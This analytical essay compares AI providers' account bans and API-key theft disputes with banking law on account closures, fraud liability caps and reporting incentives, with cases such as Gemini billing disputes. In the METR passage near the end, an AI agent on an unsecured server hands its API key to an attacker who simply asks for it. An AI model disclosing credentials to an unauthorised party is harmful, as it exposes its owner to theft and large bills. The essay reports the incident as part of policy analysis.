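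Banks have also dropped classes of customers for other reasons. OCC (2025) reviewed the nine largest national banks it supervises. According to Winston & Strawn's *OCC Releases Preliminary Findings from Debanking Investigation*, it alleged that the banks restricted nine industries between 2020 and 2023, including coal, firearms, and oil and gas exploration, to protect their own reputations.

The cost of checking customers may also explain some decisions by AI providers. OpenAI considers only researchers at approved organisations for its vetted biology access. Vetting one institution covers many scientists, while vetting an independent biologist takes time and brings in one subscription. If cost is the reason, a biologist who complains of being treated as dangerous has misunderstood the refusal, and better evidence of good character won't change it.

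### Penalties for freezing and keeping money

Regulators have punished companies for how they handled frozen and closed accounts. Chime, an American payment app, offers accounts and debit cards through partner banks. Its policy was to refund a customer's balance within 14 days of closing an account. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, found that thousands of customers had waited longer, some for more than 90 days. In May 2024 it ordered Chime to pay those customers at least $1.3 million, plus a penalty of $3.25 million. The order let Chime keep closing accounts but not delay the refunds. An AI provider that keeps a banned customer's prepaid credit is in a similar position, except that its terms usually allow it to do so.

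A larger case concerned wrongful freezes of Bank of America prepaid cards, which several states used to pay unemployment benefits during the pandemic. Fraud was widespread, and in late 2020 the bank began using an automated filter that froze cards based on a few simple flags. Customers then struggled to get them unfrozen. In July 2022 the bureau fined the bank $100 million, and the OCC, which regulates national banks, fined it another $125 million. The bank also had to compensate customers. The regulators accepted that the fraud was real but objected that the bank had replaced reasonable investigations with the filter and had left people without benefits they were living on.

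### New rules on notice and reasons

Until 2026, UK law allowed a bank to end an open-ended account contract with two months' notice and no explanation. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment)* (2025) describes this as insufficient for customers who need to find another bank. *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) lengthen the notice to 90 days for contracts made on or after 28 April 2026. The bank must also give reasons "sufficiently detailed and specific" for the customer to understand the decision, and explain how to complain, including any right to go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes independently. DLA Piper's *Terminating payment services* (2025) notes that the rules cover online payment companies as well as banks.

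Customers get much less in some circumstances:

| Situation | Minimum notice | Reasons required |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary closure, contract made on or after 28 April 2026 | 90 days | Yes |
| Ordinary closure, older contract | Two months | No |
| Customer harassed staff, or gave false information without which the bank would have refused the contract | None, but the bank must send notice without delay | Yes |
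| Bank has reasonable grounds to suspect a link to serious crime | None | No |
| Bank cannot complete its legally required checks on the customer | None | No |

Closures that a regulator or immigration law requires are also exempt, and a larger business can agree to give up the protection altogether.

The exemption for serious crime matters most to innocent customers, because the legal definition includes fraud and money laundering. An early draft required the bank to have a reasonable belief that a crime was involved. Financial firms told HM Treasury that this standard was too hard to meet, so it was lowered to reasonable grounds to suspect. A customer whom the bank mistakes for a launderer may therefore not get the 90 days and explanation that the bank must now give a customer it finds unprofitable.

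HM Treasury expects the rules to cost firms £76.1 million over ten years, or about £7.6 million a year across the whole industry, so the ordinary duty to explain closures does not look ruinous.

Freezes fall under a separate rule in the UK's 2017 payment regulations. A firm that blocks a card or similar means of payment must normally tell the customer why, but need not if the explanation would compromise reasonable security measures. This exception is more sensible than one based on the kind of crime, because a firm that suspects fraud can sometimes explain the block without doing harm.

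In the United States, the executive order *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (White House, 2025) deals more with the grounds for closing accounts than with the procedure. It directed bank regulators to stop using "reputation risk" in ways that could lead to closures over customers' politics, religion or lawful business. It also gave lenders in the government's small business loan programmes 120 days to look for customers they had unlawfully turned away on these grounds, notify them and offer them service again. The order gives other customers no right to notice or reasons, and nobody can enforce it in court against the government.

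The order calls for "individualized, objective, and risk-based" decisions, but its definition of wrongful closure covers only political and religious grounds and disfavoured lawful businesses. It is therefore unlikely to help a remittance firm that a bank drops because of monitoring costs. The rule that followed binds regulators and puts no obligations on banks, according to the FDIC's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prohibit Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026). It took effect on 9 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators*, 2026).

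### Does giving reasons help abusers?

The argument for withholding reasons has three premises:

1. A reason reveals how the company detected the misuse.
2. Abusers use what they learn to avoid detection next time.
3. The extra harm they do outweighs the harm that silence does to innocent customers.

People who defend secrecy tend to stress the danger from abusers and leave the comparison unstated, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

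Whether a reason reveals a method depends on how detailed the reason is. The table lists what an AI provider could disclose, from least to most revealing.

| What the provider discloses | How it helps an innocent customer | What an abuser learns |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | They can answer the right accusation | Little, unless they were breaking several rules |
| The approximate date and the key or login involved | They can check their logs or find a leak | Which of their activities drew attention |
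| Some of the flagged requests | They can explain them, or deny sending them | Which wording to change |
| The signal, such as a shared payment card | They can explain a coincidence | What to change next time |
| The exact threshold | Hardly at all | How much they can do without being caught |

The top and bottom rows are easy to decide. Resellers already know that they were reselling, so naming that rule tells them almost nothing, whereas log4j, the researcher who was taking apart a television, could have answered a charge of "Cyber Abuse" far better given the date and the project. Publishing thresholds would be foolish. Whether to disclose the signal is harder to decide, because an innocent customer who shares a card with a banned relative may need the same information a fraudster wants.

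Abusers learn from precise information. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and because the figure is public, launderers keep deposits just under it. That pattern can itself be detected, so FFIEC suggests filters for amounts slightly below the limit. US regulators publish these sample filters but forbid banks to reveal individual suspicious activity reports. Banks keep their own filter settings private, though the legal secrecy mainly protects particular investigations.

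Large-scale abusers can also work out why accounts are closed without being told. Suppose a reseller opens 200 accounts, paying for 100 with one card and the rest with separate cards. If the provider closes 60 of the first group and 10 of the second, the reseller learns that sharing a card makes closure more likely. An ordinary customer has one account and can't run this experiment. So withholding reasons keeps more information from innocent customers than from professional abusers, although it may still work against amateurs.

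Whether secrecy prevents more harm than it causes depends on the kind of misuse. Suppose a provider bans 1,000 accounts, 100 of them wrongly, and that telling customers which rule they were accused of breaking would help 30 more innocent customers get their accounts back. If each recovered account is worth an average of $2,000 to its owner, the total benefit is $60,000. Withholding the reason is better only if disclosing it would lead the 900 abusers to do an average of more than $67 of extra damage each. That seems unlikely if they are resellers. But if they include a gang that steals companies' data, one better-hidden attack could cost far more than $60,000. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why withholding reasons for particular kinds of misuse may make more sense than withholding them for every ban.

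Withholding reasons from customers also shields bad decisions from challenge. *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics* (Brown, 2026) reports on the OCC's October review of nearly 100,000 complaints and 420,000 pages of documents from nine banks. The OCC found that the banks mostly lacked clear standards for judging reputational risk. In 2021, PNC refused credit to a media company after employees raised concerns about its conservative owners, and Capital One turned away both abortion rights groups and a gun rights organisation. The OCC could not say how common such refusals were, and not every case proved discrimination. It accepted that money laundering rules can justify refusing a customer but warned that banks could use them as a "pretext". Customers who are given no reason can't tell whether this has happened to them.

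### Giving part of the reason, or showing it to someone else

A provider could tell the customer which rule was broken, the approximate date and the API key involved without revealing the signal that flagged the account. FinCEN's list of what banks may tell customers is a useful model, since it includes suspected fraud and the disputed transactions but not any suspicious activity report. If the account may have been hijacked, the provider should send the details to a contact it has verified again, because the thief may be reading the owner's email.

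British courts have faced a harder version of this problem. The government once used secret evidence to restrict the movements of terrorism suspects. The suspects could not see this evidence, but security-cleared lawyers could challenge it for them. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009), the House of Lords held that a suspect must still learn enough about the allegations to give those lawyers effective instructions. Losing an AI account is a far smaller matter, and a private company doesn't have a government's obligations. Still, it is hard to see why a banned software developer can't be told the gist of the case against them when terrorism suspects can.

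The Financial Ombudsman Service can accept evidence from a bank in confidence and give the customer only a summary. An AI provider could agree to a similar arrangement, in which an independent reviewer reads the full file and overturns the ban if the evidence is weak. The reviewer could also question the customer without revealing the signal that led to the ban, by asking every appellant to list their devices, locations, payment methods and colleagues. Asking only who else uses the payment card would reveal it.

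This works only if the file is accurate. According to the OCC, JPMorgan employees altered internal records to remove references to a rejected retailer's political orientation. JPMorgan says its policies prohibit political discrimination and that it has improved its practices. An AI provider would need to preserve the original flag, the reviewer's notes and the time of each decision in a form that staff can't edit later.

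Secrecy can also be temporary. If police are following thieves who use a stolen key, telling the key's owner too early might spoil the investigation, although the owner's losses continue. That could justify a few weeks of silence, with somebody senior approving each extension, but not silence a year later, when the thieves have moved on and the owner still has a ban on record.

### How AI providers differ from banks

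The law forbids banks to discuss suspicious activity reports, but no general law forbids AI providers to tell customers why they closed an account. Special restrictions, such as a court order not to reveal a request for data, can apply to only a few bans. An AI provider that refuses to name the rule behind a ban is therefore usually making a business decision, and it should have to defend that decision on its merits.

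Banks need licences, and regulators inspect them. FFIEC tells examiners to review individual decisions about whether to file a report, and banks must keep the supporting documents for five years, so the state can read a file that the customer can't see. When an AI provider bans somebody, usually nobody outside the company reads the evidence. Inspection doesn't prevent every abuse, as the OCC's findings show, but those findings exist because a regulator could demand 420,000 pages. Secrecy is therefore harder to justify for AI providers than for banks, at least until the providers accept a comparable outside check.

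Losing a bank account usually does more harm than losing an AI account. People need a bank account to receive wages and pay rent, and a bank that closes one may be holding all their money. Most subscribers who lose an AI model can sign up with a competitor the same day, although they may lose their past conversations, so they have a weaker claim to 90 days' notice. A company whose product runs on one provider's model faces a loss more like that of a shop that can no longer take card payments. For that company, the British rule is a reasonable starting point when nobody suspects misuse.

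Ninety days' notice would be far too long when a provider suspects misuse, because a break-in can be over within hours. A provider that has to close an account within minutes can't give advance notice, but it can still explain the closure by email that evening, naming the rule and the API key involved.

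## Who pays for a compromise, and why victims may keep quiet

A customer can learn from an email which API key was stolen and still not know who will pay for the thief's usage. Google Cloud has reported thefts that cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a much smaller bill can ruin a small firm. To get the money back, the customer has to tell the provider that a thief misused the account, and the provider may respond by suspending it.

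### Caps on losses in payment law

Banks and card companies have faced this problem for decades, and lawmakers have put most of the loss on them. In the United States, eCFR's *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* sets the rule for debit cards and other electronic transfers. A consumer who tells the bank within two business days of learning that a card is lost or stolen can lose at most $50. One who takes longer can lose up to $500. Losses are unlimited only if the consumer does not report a theft within 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing it, and then only for later transfers that an earlier report would have stopped.

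Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, gives the example of a consumer who learns on Monday that their card has been stolen. The thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, and the consumer calls the bank on Friday. The bank can make the consumer pay $500 of the $700. If the consumer had called on Wednesday, the thief would have taken only $100 and the consumer would have paid $50 of it. That would have saved the consumer $450 and the bank $150. Benton adds that the bank can't charge customers more for being careless, even if they wrote the PIN on the card, and can't raise the limits by contract.

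Credit card holders, including some businesses, get more protection. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Special credit card provisions* limits a cardholder's loss to $50 and counts organisations as cardholders. A card company can agree different terms with an organisation only if it issues ten or more cards for the organisation's employees, and the bureau gives a business with three employees as an example that is too small. If a thief orders goods online with just the card number, the cardholder owes nothing. An API key is rather like a card number on its own, because anyone who has the key can spend with it.

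The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015) limits a customer's liability for payments made by a thief to €50. Customers owe nothing if they could not have noticed the theft before the payment, if their payment company didn't require strong authentication (two independent proofs of identity), or if the payment was made after they reported the theft. But customers who were grossly negligent bear the whole loss, and a business can agree to give up the protection.

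### What cloud and AI contracts say

Cloud and AI companies usually make the customer bear the loss. In a contract for British public sector buyers, Google (2026) makes the customer responsible for the security of its passwords, "including any keys for Google APIs", and "for any use of its Account". This wording covers Workspace, Google's office software, but Google Cloud's 2019 terms were much the same. OpenAI and Anthropic also make users responsible for activity on their accounts.

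Google's 2019 terms also required customers to report unauthorised use "as promptly as possible". Bank customers have a similar duty, but they get a limit on their losses in return, which Google's customers did not.

| | Most the customer can lose | Charges after a report | If the customer was careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| US debit card | $50, or $500 after two business days, or more if they ignore a statement | None | Same limits |
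| US credit card | $50 | None | Same limit |
| EU payment | €50 | None | The whole loss, if grossly negligent |
| Typical cloud or AI contract | The whole bill | Anything the key spends before it stops working | The whole bill |

The last row can matter even to a customer who reacts at once, because deleted Google keys could keep working for up to 23 minutes. Johnson (2026) notes that the risk is greater because Google automatically raises customers' billing limits.

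A customer who pays the provider by credit card probably can't rely on the $50 limit either, because the thief used the API key and the provider then charged the card under a contract the customer had accepted.

There are good reasons to make customers responsible for their keys. Only the customer can keep a key off a public web page, and a customer who never pays for a leak has less reason to prevent one. The provider has also used computing power to serve the thief's requests. But the provider can see spending as it happens and stop it, while the customer may be asleep.

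There is some evidence that making companies bear the loss improves their security. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the security researcher Ross Anderson compared how countries handled disputed cash machine withdrawals. American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while customers in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands had to prove the bank wrong. Anderson wrote that American banks suffered much less fraud, although they spent less on security. The countries differed in other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the burden of proof caused the difference. But AI providers have a similar incentive problem, since they earn revenue from stolen usage when the victim pays.

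### The $82,314 bill

In February 2026 a developer who posts on Reddit as RatonVaquero said that a thief had spent $82,314 in 48 hours with their firm's Gemini API key. The three-developer firm in Mexico normally spent $180 a month. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* reports that the firm deleted the key, replaced its other credentials and filed a report with the FBI.

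The developer said a Google representative cited the company's "Shared Responsibility Model", which requires customers to secure their own access, and indicated that the charges would probably stand. The developer said paying them would bankrupt the firm. Maruccia reported in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that, according to the firm, Google had not offered to adjust the bill.

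It isn't known how the thief got the key, and the answer affects how much blame the firm deserves. Shortly after the theft, The Hacker News reported that Truffle Security, a company that looks for leaked credentials, had found 2,863 working Google keys on the public internet. Developers had put them there for services such as maps, following older guidance that such keys were safe to share. When a team member switched on Gemini for the same project, the old keys gained access to it without warning. Google at first considered this intended behaviour, then began blocking leaked keys from using Gemini.

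If the Mexican firm lost its key this way, it was no more negligent than the developer of Kinta, whose published key also gained access to Gemini. If someone at the firm pasted a Gemini key into public code, the firm was careless, but an equally careless American credit card holder would owe at most $50. In either case, the firm ran up charges of more than 450 times its normal monthly bill in two days. The firm's developer reasonably asked why Google hadn't frozen the service until somebody could check.

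### The taxi firm and Google's two answers

A small Polish taxi dispatch company describes a smaller dispute in *$13,946 in unauthorized Gemini API charges* (2026). It says that on 10 July 2026, while its staff slept, someone sent 1,041,183 requests to Gemini in 90 minutes. The company had spent $72 on Gemini in June, and the largest of its last eight invoices for all its projects was $346.

Every request came through one service account. The firm had created it about 18 months earlier to try Dialogflow, Google's tool for building chatbots, and says it hadn't used the account since. The account's only permission was for Dialogflow, so the firm doesn't understand how the account could reach Gemini.

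The traffic stopped at 02:35 UTC, when Google automatically cut the firm's quota. At 03:09 Google's security team opened a case, telling the firm that its project "may have been compromised" and used for something like unauthorised resale or distillation, and that Google might suspend it within 24 hours. But Google's billing reviewers later concluded that "no evidence of abuse or unauthorized activity exists" and refused a refund. The firm asked for a new review on 30 July, this time with evidence from Google's own logs. The firm concedes that it first described the service account inaccurately, which may be why the first review found nothing.

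Only the firm's side is public. Even if it is accurate, both teams may have followed their own rules, because suspicion can justify a suspension while a refund may require proof. Suppose both teams thought there was a 40% chance that a thief was responsible. The security team could reasonably threaten to suspend the project, since the threshold for acting on a suspected break-in can be as low as 10%. A billing team that required better than even odds would refuse the refund. An honest customer would then face suspension because of the theft and still have to pay the thief's charges.

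US payment law makes this harder. Under the debit card rule, a bank that learns of circumstances suggesting an unauthorised transfer may be treated as notified even if the customer hasn't called, which can limit what it charges the customer. A credit card company must investigate reasonably before charging a cardholder for disputed spending. The CFPB suggests comparing the disputed purchases with earlier ones, and the taxi firm has a strong case on that test.

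### Who gets a refund

*Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* (Johnson, May 2026) described several Google Cloud customers who said thieves had used their API keys. After the article appeared, Google reimbursed Isuru Fonseka and Rod Danan, the two customers who had spoken on the record, but kept its policy of automatically raising customers' spending limits.

In *$6,982.53 unauthorized Gemini API charges, 12 days into Billing/Finance review*, another customer wrote that they were posting publicly because attention from Google's staff on the forum had been "the unlock for comparable cases", including Fonseka's and Danan's. Google might have paid both men anyway, but public attention also seems to help customers who appeal bans.

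Google may accept that a thief was responsible and still not return the money promptly. Karin Gustafsson, of a Swedish wellness company, says thieves used its Gemini keys in April 2026 to run up charges of more than 200,000 kronor, roughly $20,000. She writes in *Production project hijacked April 23, 200,000+ SEK fraud, 5 open support cases* (2026) that Google approved the company's appeal on the grounds of hijacking, and that a support agent then promised not to suspend the account while the case was open. She says Google reserved about 29,000 kronor on the company's card an hour and a half later, and suspended one of the company's live projects again the next day.

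By 1 July, Gustafsson says, Google had credited about 191,000 kronor on paper, but none of the roughly 48,000 the company had already paid had reached its bank. Google had also closed one of the company's billing accounts while the two companies were still disputing a quarter of the charges.

In a similar complaint, *Unexpected €5k Gemini API spike in under 1 hour*, a small company says Google suspended its account for suspected hijacking and then reopened it, but the company still couldn't use Gemini and still owed about €4,200. For both companies, the bill and their access remained unresolved even after Google accepted or suspected a theft.

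### When silence is the better bet

Suppose a thief runs up a $14,000 bill on a company's API key, and the company notices before the provider does. It can replace the key, pay the bill and tell nobody, or it can report the theft and ask for a refund. Let *q* be the chance of a refund, *B* the bill, *s* the chance that a report leads to a suspension, and *L* the company's loss if it does. Reporting is the better bet if

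*qB* > *sL*

A company that reports a compromise might have a 50% chance of a $14,000 refund and a 20% chance of a suspension that would cost it $60,000. Reporting would then bring in $7,000 on average and cost $12,000, so the company would do better to keep quiet. If the provider offered a safe harbour that cut the chance of suspension to 2%, the expected cost would fall to $1,200 and the company would do better to report. With these figures, reporting is worthwhile only if the chance of suspension is below about 12%.

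These numbers are illustrative, and nobody outside the providers knows the real ones. The table shows how the choice changes with the assumptions.

| Situation | Expected refund | Expected loss from reporting | Better for the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $7,000 | $12,000 | Silence |
| Safe harbour cuts the chance of suspension to 2% | $7,000 | $1,200 | Reporting |
| Certain refund of all but $50, as with a credit card | $13,950 | $12,000 | Reporting, narrowly |
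| Bill of $82,314 | $41,157 | $12,000 | Reporting |
| Provider would catch and suspend 15% of silent victims anyway | $7,000 | $3,000 | Reporting |

In the starting case, a victim should report only bills above $24,000. The cases that reach the news may therefore be larger than the typical theft, although victims may also think small losses aren't worth posting about. The taxi firm had little reason to keep quiet (last row), because Google had already found the traffic and threatened suspension before the firm knew anything was wrong.

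The formula leaves out some drawbacks of staying quiet. A victim that does so may be breaking its contract, and if the provider later discovers the theft, it will probably find the victim less believable. Reporting has other drawbacks too. The company's own customers may hear about it and lose confidence, and staff may be embarrassed or worried about their jobs.

Silence also harms people who have no part in the decision. If a company replaces its stolen key without reporting the theft, the thief can no longer use that account, but the provider gets no information that might help it find the thief's other accounts or other victims of the same leak. If the company doesn't replace the key either, the thief can keep attacking people in its name.

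Suppose each report gives the provider a 10% chance of preventing a $300,000 break-in at another company, which makes a report worth $30,000 on average to other companies. A refund only moves money from the provider to the customer, so it doesn't change the overall total. In the starting case, reporting has a net benefit of $18,000, but the victim loses $5,000 on average. With the safe harbour, the net benefit is $28,800 and the victim gains $5,800.

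### Evidence that victims underreport

The available research on underreporting doesn't cover stolen AI accounts, but research on other crimes suggests that people report more when they expect to get something for it. In the US Bureau of Justice Statistics' surveys of identity theft in the 2010s, fewer than one victim in ten went to the police. The great majority contacted their bank or card company, which can refund money that the police usually can't.

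Businesses often keep quiet as well. The British government's yearly *Cyber Security Breaches Survey* has repeatedly found that only a minority of affected businesses report their worst breach to anyone outside the company. Many say the breach wasn't serious enough to report, and in some cases that will be true.

*Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compares attacks that companies disclosed with attacks they deliberately withheld but outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 3.6% in the month when a withheld attack was discovered, against 0.7% for a disclosed one. The paper concludes that managers tend to withhold the more severe attacks. But some of the larger fall may have been investors punishing the secrecy itself, and the data leave out attacks that nobody ever discovered.

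Compulsory reporting produces more reports. Britain's data protection regulator received about 3,300 reports of personal data breaches in the year from April 2017, and about 14,000 in roughly the first year after the General Data Protection Regulation made reporting compulsory in May 2018. Fewer than 0.5% of the 14,000 led to a fine or an improvement plan, so most organisations that reported had little to fear. Some of the increase probably came from companies reporting trivial incidents to be safe.

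Reporting may also reduce harm. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared American states before and after they required companies to tell people about breaches, and estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. This modest benefit came from telling consumers, who could then watch their accounts. A provider that learns of a stolen API key can do much more, since it can block the key and search for the same attacker elsewhere.

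It is uncertain how far these findings apply to AI accounts. A company that reports a data breach to a regulator doesn't usually risk losing a service it depends on, so victims could be more afraid to report a compromise to an AI provider. But a victim who can't afford the bill may have to report it anyway.

### METR's stolen key

In August, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, reported a theft that it could probably have kept from the public. In March, one of its researchers had set up a dashboard for AI agents on a personal rented server. A flaw in the app, which the researcher had built largely with AI, silently switched off its login page. An attacker, who had probably been searching newly registered websites for AI projects, asked an agent on the server for its API key, and the agent gave it. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits.

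METR says it didn't notice the theft sooner because its staff were used to huge volumes of traffic and odd errors, and its dashboard didn't show everyone when requests were hitting a limit. The AI developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill to alarm anyone, and that kind of key couldn't have a spending limit at the time. The developer apparently didn't spot the theft either. METR says it noticed the jump in usage itself, traced it to the server, and then alerted the developer.

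METR had less to lose than most victims. It owed no money, and it had a close working relationship with the developer, which was unlikely to mistake it for a reseller. Its work also depends on being trusted to report uncomfortable facts. A small firm with a $14,000 bill and only a support form for reaching the provider has none of these advantages. METR still risked making AI companies warier of sharing unreleased models with it. It showed the post to several of these companies before publishing and made minor wording changes.

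The theft also shows that victims may be silent because they don't know they have been compromised. A safe harbour that ran from the date of the theft would have been useless to METR, which took weeks to notice. The debit card rule is better designed, because its two business days begin when the customer learns of the loss.

### What providers choose to publish

Providers also have reasons to be selective about which incidents they publish. A report about a disrupted attacker warns other companies and makes the provider look vigilant, and the attacker is unlikely to dispute it. A report about a wrongful ban can support a claim for compensation. A report about hijacked customer accounts raises the question of who paid for the attacker's usage, and careless readers may assume that the provider was breached.

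Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the number of bans it overturns, which makes it look less accurate. But its half-yearly totals don't show how many banned accounts had been hijacked, and it hasn't disclosed how many Claude users had their sessions stolen. Customers' privacy doesn't justify withholding that number, since Anthropic could publish it without naming anyone.

The same EU directive that caps customers' losses requires payment companies to give regulators fraud statistics at least once a year. It also required them to report major incidents promptly and to tell customers whose money might be at risk how to limit the damage, though a newer EU law now governs incident reporting for many firms. AI providers could similarly report how many accounts they judged to be hijacked, how many of those they suspended, and what share of the disputed charges they refunded. These figures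 would show whether victims are right to fear reporting a hijacked account.

### Spending caps that are on by default

A spending cap limits the loss from a compromise whether or not the victim reports it. According to PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs*, Google now lets project owners set a monthly cap on Gemini spending, but the cap may not take effect for about ten minutes.

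Even with that delay, a cap would have helped the taxi firm. The thief was spending about $155 a minute and would have reached a $200 cap in under two minutes. Ten more minutes would have added about $1,550, for a total of about $1,750 instead of $13,946. An alert would have helped much less, because Google's notice reached the firm at 03:15 and the firm made its first repair at 07:31.

The owner has to set this cap, and the customers who most need it are probably the least likely to know about it. A provider could instead cap every small account at, say, three times its highest recent monthly bill and ask the owner to approve anything above that. But an app that suddenly became popular would stop working until its owner approved more spending. A high cap or none makes sense for a company that would lose more from an outage than from any plausible theft, and the company should make that choice.

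The EU is moving in this direction for payments. A planned reform would require payment companies to offer spending limits and ways to block payments, and to cover customers' losses if they lacked proper fraud checks (European Parliament, *Payment services deal*). It isn't law yet. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October, but Parliament still has to vote on the text (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*).

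### Designing a safe harbour

Google has previously promised to cover the costs of customers whose accounts thieves had used to mine cryptocurrency, as Weiss (2023) reported in *Google Cloud says it will reimburse customers up to $1 million*. The offer was closer to insurance than to a safe harbour, because it was for customers who paid for Google's premium security product and followed its set-up rules. Still, Google was willing to cover up to $1 million in losses that its ordinary terms left with the customer.

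A safe harbour for AI accounts would need to protect both access and money. The provider could promise not to ban a customer for what a thief did if the customer reports the theft within two business days of discovering it. It would block the stolen key but keep the rest of the account running unless the thief still had a way in. It could also limit the customer's share of the bill, perhaps to a month's normal spending, which for the taxi firm would have been a few hundred dollars.

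The main danger of refunds is customer fraud. A customer could sell a key to a reseller for $3,000, let the buyers use $14,000 worth of AI, and then report the key stolen. The customer would keep the $3,000, and the provider would bear the cost of the AI use. The provider could reduce this risk by verifying customers' identities and granting each only one automatic refund a year. A reviewer would check any second claim, since malware can steal an honest customer's credentials twice. The provider can tolerate some mistaken refunds because its prices include a profit, so a refund costs it less than the amount billed.

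Aviation has long had a version of this bargain. In late 1974 an airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. The US aviation regulator then set up a reporting programme, and NASA took it over in 1976 so that pilots would not have to report their mistakes directly to the body that could punish them. NASA removes identifying details before it shares what it learns. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though the regulator can still record the violation. The programme's protections do not cover crimes or accidents.

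An independent body could collect reports of stolen AI keys in the same way and pass on the attackers' methods to every provider, which would help providers recognise a thief who moves from one company to another. But it could not handle refunds, because the provider needs to know whose bill to reduce. The provider may also be able to identify the victim from the stolen key's traffic, so a promise not to punish victims would protect them more than removing their names.

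### Legal duties to report

Organisations already have to report some thefts of AI access, though not to the provider. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation must normally tell the regulator about a personal data breach within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The theft of an API key can count as such a breach. Truffle Security found that the exposed Google keys could open files that customers had uploaded to Gemini, and those files may contain personal information.

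Requiring every victim to report stolen keys would be hard on small companies and could discourage some from looking closely at unusual traffic. German law partly addresses this problem by barring authorities from using a compulsory breach report to fine the organisation that made it, unless the organisation consents. Providers can punish customers by suspending their accounts, so a duty to report stolen keys would need a similar limit on suspensions.

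Putting the duty on providers would be simpler, because there are fewer of them and they already have the records. A provider that finds a key on a criminal marketplace or sees one attacker using many accounts could be required to tell the owners promptly, unless police ask it to wait. Owners would no longer have to decide whether to report the compromise, and the provider could hardly treat their earlier silence as evidence of guilt.
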